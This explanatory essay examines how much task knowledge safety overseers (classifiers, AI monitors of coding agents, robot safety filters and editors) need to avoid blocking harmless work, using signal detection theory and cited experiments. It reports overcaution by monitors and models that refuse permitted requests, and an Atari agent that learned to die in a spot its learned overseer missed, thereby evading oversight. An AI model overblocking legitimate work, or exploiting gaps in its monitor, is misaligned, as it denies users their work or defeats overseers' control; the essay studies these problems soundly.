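# How much task competence a safety overseer needs to avoid overblocking

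## What a safety overseer decides, and why ignorance of the task leads to overblocking

A safety overseer is a person, a program or an AI model with the power to stop, change or remove another agent's actions or output on safety grounds. Examples include a moderator who takes down posts, a classifier that withholds a chatbot's answer, and a controller that overrides a robot's next movement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and the definition fits machine overseers equally well. An overseer that knows a good deal about danger in general but very little about the work in front of it tends to stop harmless work. It also tends to miss harm that only someone who knows the work would notice.

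Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent, an AI model that can run commands on a computer. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches sit only on the user's machine, and others sit on a server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic now has a second AI model check the agent's riskier commands before they run. This check would block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

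Blocking the deletion would be a mistake if the work on every one of those branches had already gone into the main code and the user had said earlier that the server needed clearing. The deletion would then be what the user wanted, and an overseer that stopped it would be overblocking, which means stopping, changing or removing something acceptable. The opposite error, letting a harmful action through, is called missed harm.

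Several rates describe an overseer's errors, and they are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the overseer blocks. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and recall is the share of harmful items that it blocks. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, and the overseer blocks 8 of the harmful ones and 40 of the others. The base rate is 1%, recall is 80%, and the false-positive rate is 40 out of 990, or about 4%. Precision is 8 out of 48, or about 17%.

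### Context, skill and value

The overseer could better judge the branch deletion if it knew whether "old branches" included the ones on the server, whose branches they are, and whether the user has any business deleting them. This is task context, meaning knowledge of what the agent is attempting, for whom, and what the user authorised. It is either in the conversation or known only to the user, so expertise in version control can't supply it.

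Task skill is knowing how the work is done well enough to predict what an action will lead to. For example, the command to delete a branch looks the same on the screen whether or not the branch's changes have been merged into the main code. Someone with the skill knows that deleting a merged branch loses almost nothing, while deleting an unmerged one may destroy the only shared copy of a week of a colleague's work.

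The overseer also needs to know the task's value, meaning how much is lost if it stops or changes the action. If the branch cleanup is routine housekeeping, a block does almost no harm because the user can do it tomorrow. If the team cannot release its software until the branches are gone, the same block may delay ten people by an afternoon.

Task competence consists of context, skill and value, and an overseer can have one without the others. An engineer from another firm has the skill but lacks the context. A project manager may know what the user wants and how much harm a delay would do, but have no idea what the command does. Gaube and colleagues make some of the same distinctions when they list what successful monitoring needs: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. When context is missing, the problem is mostly that the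 information isn't available, whereas an overseer who lacks skill mostly fails to interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues treat the perceived downsides of errors and interventions as another influence on interpretation. Value is better kept separate, because it enters the decision at a different point.

### The blocking threshold

Suppose the overseer has examined an action and puts the probability that it is harmful at *p*. Let *H* be the loss if a harmful action goes through, and *V* the loss if the overseer stops a harmless one. Allowing the action then costs *pH* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*V*. The overseer should block when

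*pH* > (1 − *p*)*V*, which is the same as *p* > *V* / (*V* + *H*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the blocking threshold. With *H* = 1,000 and *V* = 10, it is 10/1,010, just under 1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *V*, so the units don't matter.

Suppose another overseer estimates *p* and *H* accurately but thinks the work is worth a tenth as much. With *V* = 1, its threshold falls to 1/1,001, about 0.1%, so it blocks an action with a 0.5% chance of harm that ought to go ahead. An overseer that puts *V* at zero has a threshold of zero and blocks any action that carries any risk, which is nearly every action. Its reasoning is not at fault, because blocking is the right decision given what it thinks the work is worth.

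*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses a fuller version, which gives each of the four possible outcomes (a correct block, a missed harm, a false block, a correct pass) its own payoff. *H* is then the difference in payoff between catching a harmful action and missing it, and *V* is the difference between letting a harmless action run and stopping it. So *V* need not be the value of the whole task. If a blocked agent can reach the same goal by another route, the block only adds a detour. Anthropic designed its check with this in mind. The check returns a refusal to the agent with a reason, the agent usually finds another way, and a false block adds a single retry. A low *V* is therefore sometimes correct, and in those cases a low threshold is too.

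*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an alternative to the cost-based rule for operators who cannot put a number on *V*: fix a budget for false alarms and catch as much harm as possible within it. Choosing a budget of 1% rather than 10% still implies a view about how bad false alarms are. Even an overseer who knows how bad they are may not act on that knowledge. Lynn and colleagues report that people in detection experiments do not easily adapt their cutoff when experimenters change the payoffs.

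### Telling harmful from harmless

Task value sets the threshold that *p* has to cross, while skill and context affect *p* itself by determining whether harmful actions look more dangerous to the overseer than harmless ones do. The standard tool for separating these effects is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, meaning how well it can detect errors, from its response bias, meaning its tendency to report an error given the evidence it perceives, and ask which features of the task, the system and the person affect each. Their framework covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, provided someone first chooses a standard of fairness. Similarly,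 someone must decide what counts as harm before a safety overseer can be sensitive to it.

In the simplest form of the model, the overseer gives every action a score for how dangerous it looks. The scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution, and the scores of harmful actions follow another with the same width but a higher mean. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, *d′* ("d prime"). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity the same way for people who work with automated alarms. The overseer picks a cutoff and blocks every action that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that score above the cutoff, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that score below it.

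For a given *d′* the two rates are locked together. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, state the relation as

recall = Φ[Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + *d′*],

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a point and Φ⁻¹ runs the other way. If the overseer lowers its cutoff it misses less and overblocks more, and if it raises the cutoff the reverse happens. The only way to reduce both errors at once is to increase *d′*. In the branch case, an overseer that reacts to the word "delete" gives every deletion much the same score, and the bells sit nearly on top of each other. Let it check which branches have already gone into the main code, and the harmless deletions drop down the line.

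Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 50 harmful and 9,950 harmless. If the overseer catches 45 of the 50 harmful actions (90% recall), its cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations below the harmful peak. At a *d′* of 2, that is 0.72 standard deviations above the harmless peak, so under a normal distribution the overseer also blocks 23.6% of the harmless actions. The last column shows how many harmful actions get through if the false-positive rate is instead held at 1%, or about 100 false blocks.

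| *d′* | False-positive rate at 90% recall | False blocks | Precision | Harmful actions missed (of 50) at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | about 6,080 | 0.7% | 45 |
| 2 | 24% | about 2,350 | 1.9% | 31 |
| 3 | 4.3% | about 430 | 9.5% | 12 or 13 |
| 4 | 0.3% | about 33 | 58% | 2 |

To make the same 45 catches, the overseer in the top row of the table makes about 6,000 false blocks, while the one in the bottom row makes 33. The top-row overseer has to block so much more because it cannot tell where the harm is, and it need not be any more cautious than the other.

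The last column shows why this ignorance also causes missed harm. Someone will eventually complain about 6,000 false blocks. If the overseer then raises its cutoff until it stops only 1% of harmless actions, and *d′* is still 1, it misses 45 of the 50 harmful ones. A branch named something like "tmp-old" looks like rubbish to anyone who doesn't know that a colleague keeps unfinished work there, so its deletion gets a low risk score and goes through. Missing context also leads to missed harm. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its check had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. An experimental version that saw the agent's commands but not the user's messages instead blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

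Some experiments test fairly directly whether more task knowledge better separates the scores of right and wrong answers. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored a language model as it solved mathematics problems and raised an alarm whenever a score fell below a cutoff. The score came either from a separate model that judges mathematical steps or from the solver's own confidence in its words. Near a 30% false-alarm level, the monitors that used the mathematical judge caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those that used the solver's confidence caught about half. Both kinds of monitor used the same rule for raising alarms, and the difference came from how much the score reflected the mathematics.

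*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for evidence. Monitors had to detect whether an agent's run contained a decision that the user ought to hear about, using either raw records or a method that grounds their judgments in evidence from the run. On one benchmark, grounding raised GLM-5.3's detection rate from 70% to 80% and cut its false positive rate from 24% to 16%, which amounts to a higher *d′*. On another benchmark, grounding slightly raised GPT-5.6 Luna's detection rate but also raised its false positive rate. With 50 samples of each kind per benchmark, the small differences mean little.

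*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI overseers that accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation had to meet several criteria, such as budget and service, and the overseer saw a pool of customer reviews. In half the conditions, the reviews were not labeled by restaurant. Without labels, overseers explained roughly 60% of their wrongful rejections by saying they could not tie a review to a restaurant. With labels, that explanation disappeared, and the odds of a wrongful rejection fell to about a third. When recommendations came with the most elaborate account of how they had been checked, labels cut the most suspicious overseer's wrongful rejections from 96% to 65%.

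Chen and colleagues describe this improvement, which came from adding one word of context to each review, as a shift of the cutoff. It seems to be more than that, because the overseers still caught nearly all the bad recommendations. If false positives fall while recall stays the same, *d′* rises by definition. The published figures for the most suspicious overseer imply a rise of about 1.3.

Another result from the same experiment does look like a moving cutoff. The overseers became warier when the recommendation came with a longer account of the checks behind it. Averaged over all five overseers, with unlabelled reviews, wrongful rejections of good recommendations rose from 39% to 60%, while *d′*, which measures the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

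Instructions seem to work mostly in this second way. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 language models a range of system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator sets before any user's request arrives, and measured how often each model refused safe and unsafe requests. Refusing a request is a similar decision to stopping another agent, though not quite the same. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Making the instructions more explicit and adding a default for doubtful cases also made the models readier to refuse, but average *d′* barely moved, from 2.36 to 2.41. The choice of model strongly predicted *d′*. Three of the models were tested on only about 30 requests each, and *d′* here measures how models behave, which may fall short of what they can recognise. Still, telling an ignorant overseer to be more or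 less careful is likely to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

### When harm is rare

The precision column in the table deserves a second look. At a *d′* of 3 the overseer stops only 4.3% of harmless actions, which sounds respectable, and nine in ten of its alarms are false. Even at a *d′* of 4, with a false-positive rate of a third of one percent, 33 of its 78 alarms are wrong. The cause is the base rate. There are 199 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a tiny fraction of the harmless pile can still outnumber most of the harmful pile. Writing *b* for the base rate,

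precision = (*b* × recall) / (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), the classic treatment, applies the formula to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He also cited studies of plant operators, which suggested that most people stop believing alarms if half of them are false. Once people stop believing an overseer's alarms, it no longer protects anyone, even if it had high recall in the laboratory.

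Test sets hide this effect when harm is far more common in them than in real use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluates a detector of failed agent runs on data in which 87% of the runs had failed, and the detector's precision is at least 0.97. At a 10% false-positive rate and 63% recall, the same detector's precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from several monitors of AI agents were for safe runs. They call this a high false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false (one minus precision), and it would be higher wherever unsafe runs are rarer than in their data. A different cutoff would not have helped those monitors, because their false and genuine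 alarms had similar scores.

Extra caution is also harder to justify when bad recommendations are rare. Assuming that half of all recommendations are bad, Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra wariness produced by long accounts would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 5 in 1,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be roughly 3,000 times as harmful.

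The best cutoff depends on the base rate, on *V* and *H*, and on *d′*. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, let the true values be *H* = 1,000 and *V* = 10. Each overseer picks the cutoff it believes is best. One kind of overseer knows that *V* is 10, and the other believes that it is 1. The losses below use the true values.

| *d′* | *V* as the overseer sees it | False blocks | Harmful actions caught (of 50) | Total loss |
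|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,170 | 21 | 40,400 |
| 1 | 1 | 8,630 | 49 | 87,200 |
| 2 | 10 | 890 | 37 | 21,700 |
| 2 | 1 | 4,210 | 48 | 43,900 |
| 3 | 10 | 420 | 45 | 9,300 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,670 | 49 | 17,800 |
| 4 | 10 | 150 | 48 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 1 | 550 | 50 | 5,900 |

With no overseer at all, the 50 harmful actions would cause a loss of 50,000. An overseer with a *d′* of 1 that undervalues the work tenfold causes a much larger loss, although it catches 49 of the 50 and would look excellent to anyone who counted only catches. With a *d′* of 2, the same overseer is barely better than none. Undervaluing the work roughly doubles the loss in every pair of rows, which adds about 47,000 at a *d′* of 1 but under 3,000 at a *d′* of 4. An overseer that can tell harmful actions from harmless ones seldom faces a doubtful case, so a wrong estimate of *V* seldom does harm. These figures depend on the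 numbers chosen and on bell curves that real scores will match only roughly. They also leave out the effort of raising *d′*, which may take a few lines of context for some tasks and years of training for others.

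## Safety filters that enforce fixed limits without knowing the task

An overseer that badly undervalues the work can do more damage than no overseer at all, but roboticists have made a serious case that an overseer can ignore the value of the work entirely. Their overseers are safety filters, which pass safe actions unchanged and replace unsafe ones before the machine carries them out. The roboticists claim that if a filter predicts danger well enough, an agent that practises with it will learn to do its task as well as any safe agent could, even though the filter has no information about the task.

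The claim concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which changes the state and earns a numerical reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and its return, which is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The reward alone defines the task's value, so a filter with no access to the reward has no information about that value.

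### The safe set and the perfect filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example simple enough to work by hand. A controller opens and closes the valve that feeds a 100-litre hot-water tank. The state is the water level and the time since the valve last moved, and the reward is higher when the heater uses less energy. The controller has to learn how energy use varies with the water level, because nobody knows this in advance. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the failure set contains the states in which it has done either.

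Keeping the tank out of the failure set requires looking ahead, because the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Water can enter at up to 2 litres a second, and none may leave, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank before the controller can close it again. Alshiekh and colleagues' filter, which they call a shield, refuses to open the valve above 93 litres. That limit depends on the flow rates and the three-second rule, but not on the heater's energy consumption.

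The same idea works for any machine. In control engineering, the maximal controlled-invariant safe set, or safe set for short, is the largest set of states from which the agent can always avoid failure, whatever its surroundings do. A car that needs twelve metres to stop and is ten metres from a wall is outside the safe set, although it hasn't hit anything yet.

A perfect filter passes every action that is certain to keep the agent inside the safe set and replaces any other action with one that is. By definition, it never overblocks and never misses harm. Practical filters fall short, and *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) measures how far using ε-restrictiveness. At ε = 0, the filter intervenes only when no safe course would remain after the proposed action. A larger ε allows it to intervene more readily.

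### The separation theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves three results about training with a perfect safety filter, assuming that training always starts inside the safe set, the rules of the environment and the filter stay fixed, and rewards are bounded. The agent never fails during training, whatever actions it chooses. Any learning algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it. An agent that has learned the best policy in the filtered environment, and keeps the filter in deployment, achieves the same long-run return as the best policy that has no chance of failing.

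The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. To the agent, an unsafe action is simply a button that does the same thing as some safe button. This is still an ordinary learning problem with fixed rules, so the usual convergence proofs apply. The agent can bring about any safe action by proposing it, and it can't bring about anything else. Write φ(*s*, *a*) for the action that the filter lets through when the agent proposes *a* in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the reward from an action plus the discounted return expected afterwards. Then in every state

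max over all *a* of *Q*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) = max over safe *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The left side is the best the filtered agent can do, and the right side is the best an agent limited to safe actions can do. The two are equal in every state for any estimate of future return used in *Q*, so the best achievable returns are equal too. If the trained agent falls slightly short of the optimum in the filtered environment, the agent and filter together fall short by the same amount in the real one.

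This result holds however clumsy the filter's replacement actions are, as long as they are safe. If a robot proposes to drive into a wall, the filter may brake when steering would have been better, but after enough practice the robot will propose steering itself. Engineers could therefore build one filter for a robot and reuse it for any number of tasks, provided the robot's dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

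The blocking threshold *V*/(*V* + *H*) also shows why the filter can ignore the value of the work. If no benefit could justify the harm, *H* is in effect infinite and the threshold is zero whatever *V* is. An ordinary overseer with that threshold would block nearly everything, but a perfect filter would not, because it can tell exactly which actions carry no risk. The theorem therefore still assumes task competence. A perfect filter has all the task skill relevant to predicting failure, but it does not use the value of the work or its context.

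Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A small wheeled robot either drove to a fixed goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall, or drove as fast as it could along a circle inside a wall. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious fallback policy, and allowed the action if the robot could come safely to rest. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of how close the robot was to unavoidable failure. They compared the filters with a standard learner, whose episodes ended at any violation, and with constrained policy optimisation, a method that limits the expected number of violations. They ran each method with five random seeds.

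The robot committed no violations in either task with the rollout filter and some with the value filter, though fewer than under either baseline. In the goal task, both filtered agents matched the standard learner's return, while constrained policy optimisation needed much longer training to reach a similar return. In the circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned faster than the others and finished with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because an unfiltered learner driving fast along a circle close to a wall crashes often and gains little from the crashes.

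These results fit the theorem, but the safety policy behind the filters trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The value filter also depended partly on the task. It had no access to the reward itself, but the researchers tried several levels of strictness and chose one for each task, looking for the highest return and the fewest violations.

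### Who decides what counts as failure

The theorem takes the failure set as given. This seems harmless for walls and pillars, since hardly any task requires a robot to crash. But in another test, Alshiekh and colleagues used *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. Their safety rules required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and forbade it to surface with plenty of oxygen but no divers aboard. Writing the second rule required knowing what the game is about.

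A failure set can also include actions that help with the task. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block any action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. In *Space Invaders*, the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers. This rule forbids a useful strategy, in which the player shoots a narrow slit through a barrier and attacks from behind it. The agent did not seem to use that strategy, so blocking it did no harm, but a better player might have lost points.

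The theorem would still hold for a filter that enforced the barrier rule perfectly, because it compares the agent only with other policies that obey the rule. For the same reason, it does not show that the rule is a good one. In this case the overblocking comes from the definition of failure, so improving the filter's predictions would not remove it.

What counts as unsafe often depends on the task. A robot sent to press a button must touch it, so its filter has to distinguish that contact from a collision. In the branch cleanup case, a filter could predict every consequence of the deletion and still be unable to tell whether the user had authorised it. Fixed limits work best for outcomes that almost everyone agrees must not happen, whatever the task.

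### Overblocking caused by uncertainty about safety

Even with the right failure set, a filter has to work out which states are safe. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide has to pass through a doorway 0.9 m wide. When centred, it has 0.15 m to spare on each side. The filter has only an inexact estimate of the robot's position, so it adds a safety margin on each side. With a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 1.0 m and the filter blocks every attempt. With a margin of 0.1 m, the robot needs only 0.8 m and can pass as long as its centre stays within 0.05 m of the middle.

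The two filters have equally little information about the robot's task, and the less strict one may just have a better position sensor. Telling the stricter filter that the robot is carrying urgent medicine would change nothing, because its limits are fixed. If its position estimate can be off by 0.2 m, the robot might hit the door frame if the filter let it through. The task affects only how much is lost by blocking the doorway. A robot that doesn't need to go through loses nothing, but one that does will never get through, however long it trains.

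The shield on the water tank can overblock for the same reason. If the pump in fact never delivers more than 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres is safe, and the shield blocks it only because its builders allowed for 2 litres a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given its model of the environment. But it has to block any action that could lead to failure in some environment that fits the model, so it blocks more when the model is vaguer. They name the need for such a model as the main drawback of their method.

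Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this kind of overblocking directly. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. A neural network compresses camera images and the ball's position and speed into a short list of numbers, which the filter receives. They compared compressions from three sources: the planner's own predictive model, the same model with safety labels added to its training, and a separate network trained only on safety labels. They used held-out hazardous actions to set each filter's threshold so that it would let through about 2% of hazards.

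| Source of the filter's information | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that got through | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Planner's model with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 3% | 72% |

None of these filters was trained using the ball's goal. With the separate safety network, the planner still reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and nearly twice as many as with the filter that used the planner's own model. If the filters' scores were normally distributed, the refusal rates would correspond to a *d′* of about 2.6 for the planner's model and 3.0 for the separate network.

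In a further test, Mootz and colleagues traced the filter's errors to information missing from the planner's model. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. That model had discarded the block, so the filter built on it could not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs, overblocking the safe one, and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116, missing the harm in the hazardous one. The filter on the separate network judged both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

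Making a filter more cautious also causes more overblocking when its perception is poor. When the filters were allowed to miss 20% of hazards, the one using the planner's model and the one using the separate network each refused about 4% of safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.2%, refusals rose to 67% with the planner's model but only 28% with the separate network. The experiment covers only one maze and one predictive model. The filter that did best on goals also let the ball touch the walls in 6% of episodes, compared with 1% or less for the other two.

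Some filters treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained several networks to predict what would happen next and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. In one simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. With no filter, it succeeded in 58% of attempts and failed in 41%. A filter that responded only to uncertainty from a lack of training data raised successes to 72% and cut failures to 20%, with 8% of attempts left unfinished. Another version also responded to ordinary randomness in the scene, which more data would not remove. It cut failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished, and successes fell to 54%, below the rate with no filter.

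A fixed margin for uncertainty will sometimes be too large and sometimes too small. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) proposes a filter that compares its model's predictions with subsequent sensor readings, and widens or narrows its margin according to how wrong the model has recently been. In the doorway, such a filter would start with a wide margin and might let the robot through once its position estimates had proved accurate.

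How much skill a filter needs depends partly on how early it has to act. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, such as moving the paddle in *Pong* into a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, so the human overseers needed no skill at the games. Preventing lost points in *Pong* would have required more skill, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. The overseer would have to recognize the mistake when it happened, which is much of what it takes to play well.

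Learning to recognise harm also takes examples, which are slow to collect when harm is rare. Saunders and colleagues' overseer spent about four hours on *Pong*, at 0.8 seconds per observation, and saw 120 attempted catastrophes, or one in every 166 observations. The researchers calculate that collecting as many examples would have taken 110 days if the agent had already been careful enough to attempt a catastrophe only once in every 100,000 observations.

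### Agents that learn with the filter, and agents that don't

The separation theorem applies to an agent that has trained with its filter. An agent trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, and may alternate between its own plan and the filter's corrections. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, report that separating the controller from the filter often degrades performance. In simulations and small-drone flights, they found that including the filter in training let the controller learn to account for it and improved its performance.

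*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to contests between two players, showing that with perfect filters neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. The paper also tests simulated four-legged robots in a touchdown game in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In the version with an attacker and a defender, robots trained with the filter won 77.5% of their games. Robots trained without it, whose practice games ended at any violation, won 68%. Adding the same filter to these robots after training lowered their win rate to 46% and made them no safer. Results for the unfiltered robots varied a good deal between training runs, but adding the filter also lowered the win rates of two of the other three training methods, from 51% to 42% and from 63% to 50%. The weakest method improved from 22%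 to 31%.

Many overseen agents resemble the robots that got their filter late. If a company buys a trained model and adds a filter, the filter is deployment-only unless the company retrains the model. A person whose employer introduces a new automatic check is in the same position at first. People can adapt, and so can an AI agent that receives a reason for each refusal and tries another route, but until they do, their work suffers the full effect of the filter's clumsy replacement actions. A filter with more knowledge of the task could choose better replacements.

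An agent that learns with a filter in place can also learn to exploit the filter's gaps. After 4.5 hours of human oversight, Saunders and colleagues replaced the person with a neural network trained to imitate the person's blocking decisions. The network blocked every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders* without stopping the agent from learning to play well. It failed in *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of that level, where points are easier to collect than on the next one, so the agent could gain from any death that the network failed to recognise. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die unblocked by moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

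The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 frames used to train the network. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. This is a large improvement, but it falls short of the complete protection that the theorem guarantees for a perfect filter. An overseer with a perfect filter can ignore the reward because the filter blocks every unsafe action. When the filter is imperfect, knowing the reward helps predict where the agent will look for unsafe actions. Someone who knew the scoring rules of *Road Runner* could have predicted that the agent would search for ways to die on the first level, and checked there for dangers the network missed.

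### When harm has a price

The perfect filter forbids harm outright. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast such limits, which must hold at every step, with the more common approach in safe reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises its return while keeping the expected total harm below a set amount. A standard way to solve this problem replaces the reward *r* with *r* − λ*c*, where *c* is the harm done and λ is the penalty per unit of harm. The penalty rises if the agent exceeds the set amount and falls if the agent stays below it.

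Oh and colleagues object that a budget for expected harm can permit a rare catastrophe, which is a strong objection for a robot working near people. But their own method needs a safe set that contains at least one state. If every action carries some small chance of failure, as nearly every effective drug carries some risk to the patient, no state is safe in the required sense, and a filter that tolerated no risk would block every action. The treatment-planning system that Kushwaha and colleagues sketch therefore combines a hard cap on the dose with a nonzero limit on the probability of death.

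Once some risk is allowed, the value of the work matters again. Suppose a delivery robot has a collision budget of 1% a day and two shortcuts that each carry a 1% risk, one saving a minute and the other an hour. A filter that enforces only the budget will allow whichever shortcut the robot proposes first. If the robot has practised under the budget and can see how much remains, it may learn to save it for the better shortcut, so the filter still doesn't need the reward. But somebody had to choose 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%, and a sensible choice depends on what the deliveries are worth. If the overseer has to decide case by case whether a risk is worth taking, it needs its own estimate of *V*, which some learned safety editors now compute.

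## Safety editors that estimate what a change costs the task

When a safety filter rejects an action, it has to replace it with another, and several safe ones are usually available. A delivery robot heading for a bin can avoid a collision by stopping, backing away, or passing the bin on either side, but one of these may make the robot ten minutes late while another causes no delay. A safety editor is a filter that learns from experience how to change unsafe actions, and some editors choose between changes by estimating how much each would reduce task performance.

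*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) introduces SEditor, a system with an editor of this kind and two neural networks, the proposer and the editor. The proposer takes the state and outputs an action without regard to safety. The editor takes the state and the proposed action and outputs an adjustment. The system adds twice the adjustment to the proposed action, clips the result to the permitted range and carries it out. An adjustment of 0 leaves the proposed action unchanged. If steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), an adjustment of 1 turns a full left into a full right, so the editor can completely override the proposer.

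Neither network starts with any information about which states are dangerous. At each step the environment gives a reward for progress on the task, and a penalty of 1 if the robot breaks a safety rule, for example by touching an obstacle. From this experience the system trains two critics, networks that predict the consequences of an action. The task critic estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total task reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and from all later steps. The safety critic estimates *Q*c(*s*, *a*), the violations still to come, counted as a negative number. Because this estimate includes future violations, the editor can learn to brake well before the robot reaches an obstacle.

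Write *â* for the proposal and *a* for the edited action. The proposer learns to maximise *Q*(*s*, *a*), so it earns credit only for what happens after the edit. The editor learns to maximise

−*d*(*a*, *â*) + λ*Q*c(*s*, *a*),

where *d* is the cost of the edit and λ is the penalty per violation, which adjusts itself to a target as in other constrained methods.

Yu and colleagues give two reasons for using two networks. First, avoiding an obstacle often takes only a short look ahead, while reaching a distant goal takes a long one, so the editor has the easier problem and may learn it sooner. Second, the editor helps the proposer explore. A single network that is penalized for collisions may learn to keep away from obstacles, but an editor replaces the proposer's unsafe actions with safe ones, so the proposer can keep exploring. On one example map, a single-network learner avoided the obstacles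 after a tenth of its training but stayed in a small area and took some time to find the goal, while SEditor soon explored the gaps between the obstacles.

### Two ways to measure the cost of an edit

Most earlier systems of this type measured the cost of an edit by the squared distance between the two actions, *d* = ‖*a* − *â*‖². SEditor uses a hinge loss on the task critic's estimates:

*d* = max(0, *Q*(*s*, *â*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)).

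Suppose the proposal is worth 10 but would hit an obstacle, and there are two equally safe edits.

| Edit | Squared distance | Value of the edited action | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to the left | 0.09 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.4 to the right | 0.16 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

An editor that minimises distance, meaning the size of the steering change, goes left around the obstacle and loses 2 units of task value, while one that minimises the hinge loss goes right and loses half a unit. The goal might lie just to the right of the obstacle, and an editor can't tell this from the size of the steering change.

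The hinge loss never falls below zero, so a safe edit worth 11 would have a loss of 0, the same as one worth 10. The editor therefore gains nothing by improving on the proposal and can concentrate on safety. When an edit lowers the task's value, the editor's objective becomes the usual trade-off between task reward and weighted harm, *Q*(*s*, *a*) + λ*Q*c(*s*, *a*), apart from a term that the editor can't influence.

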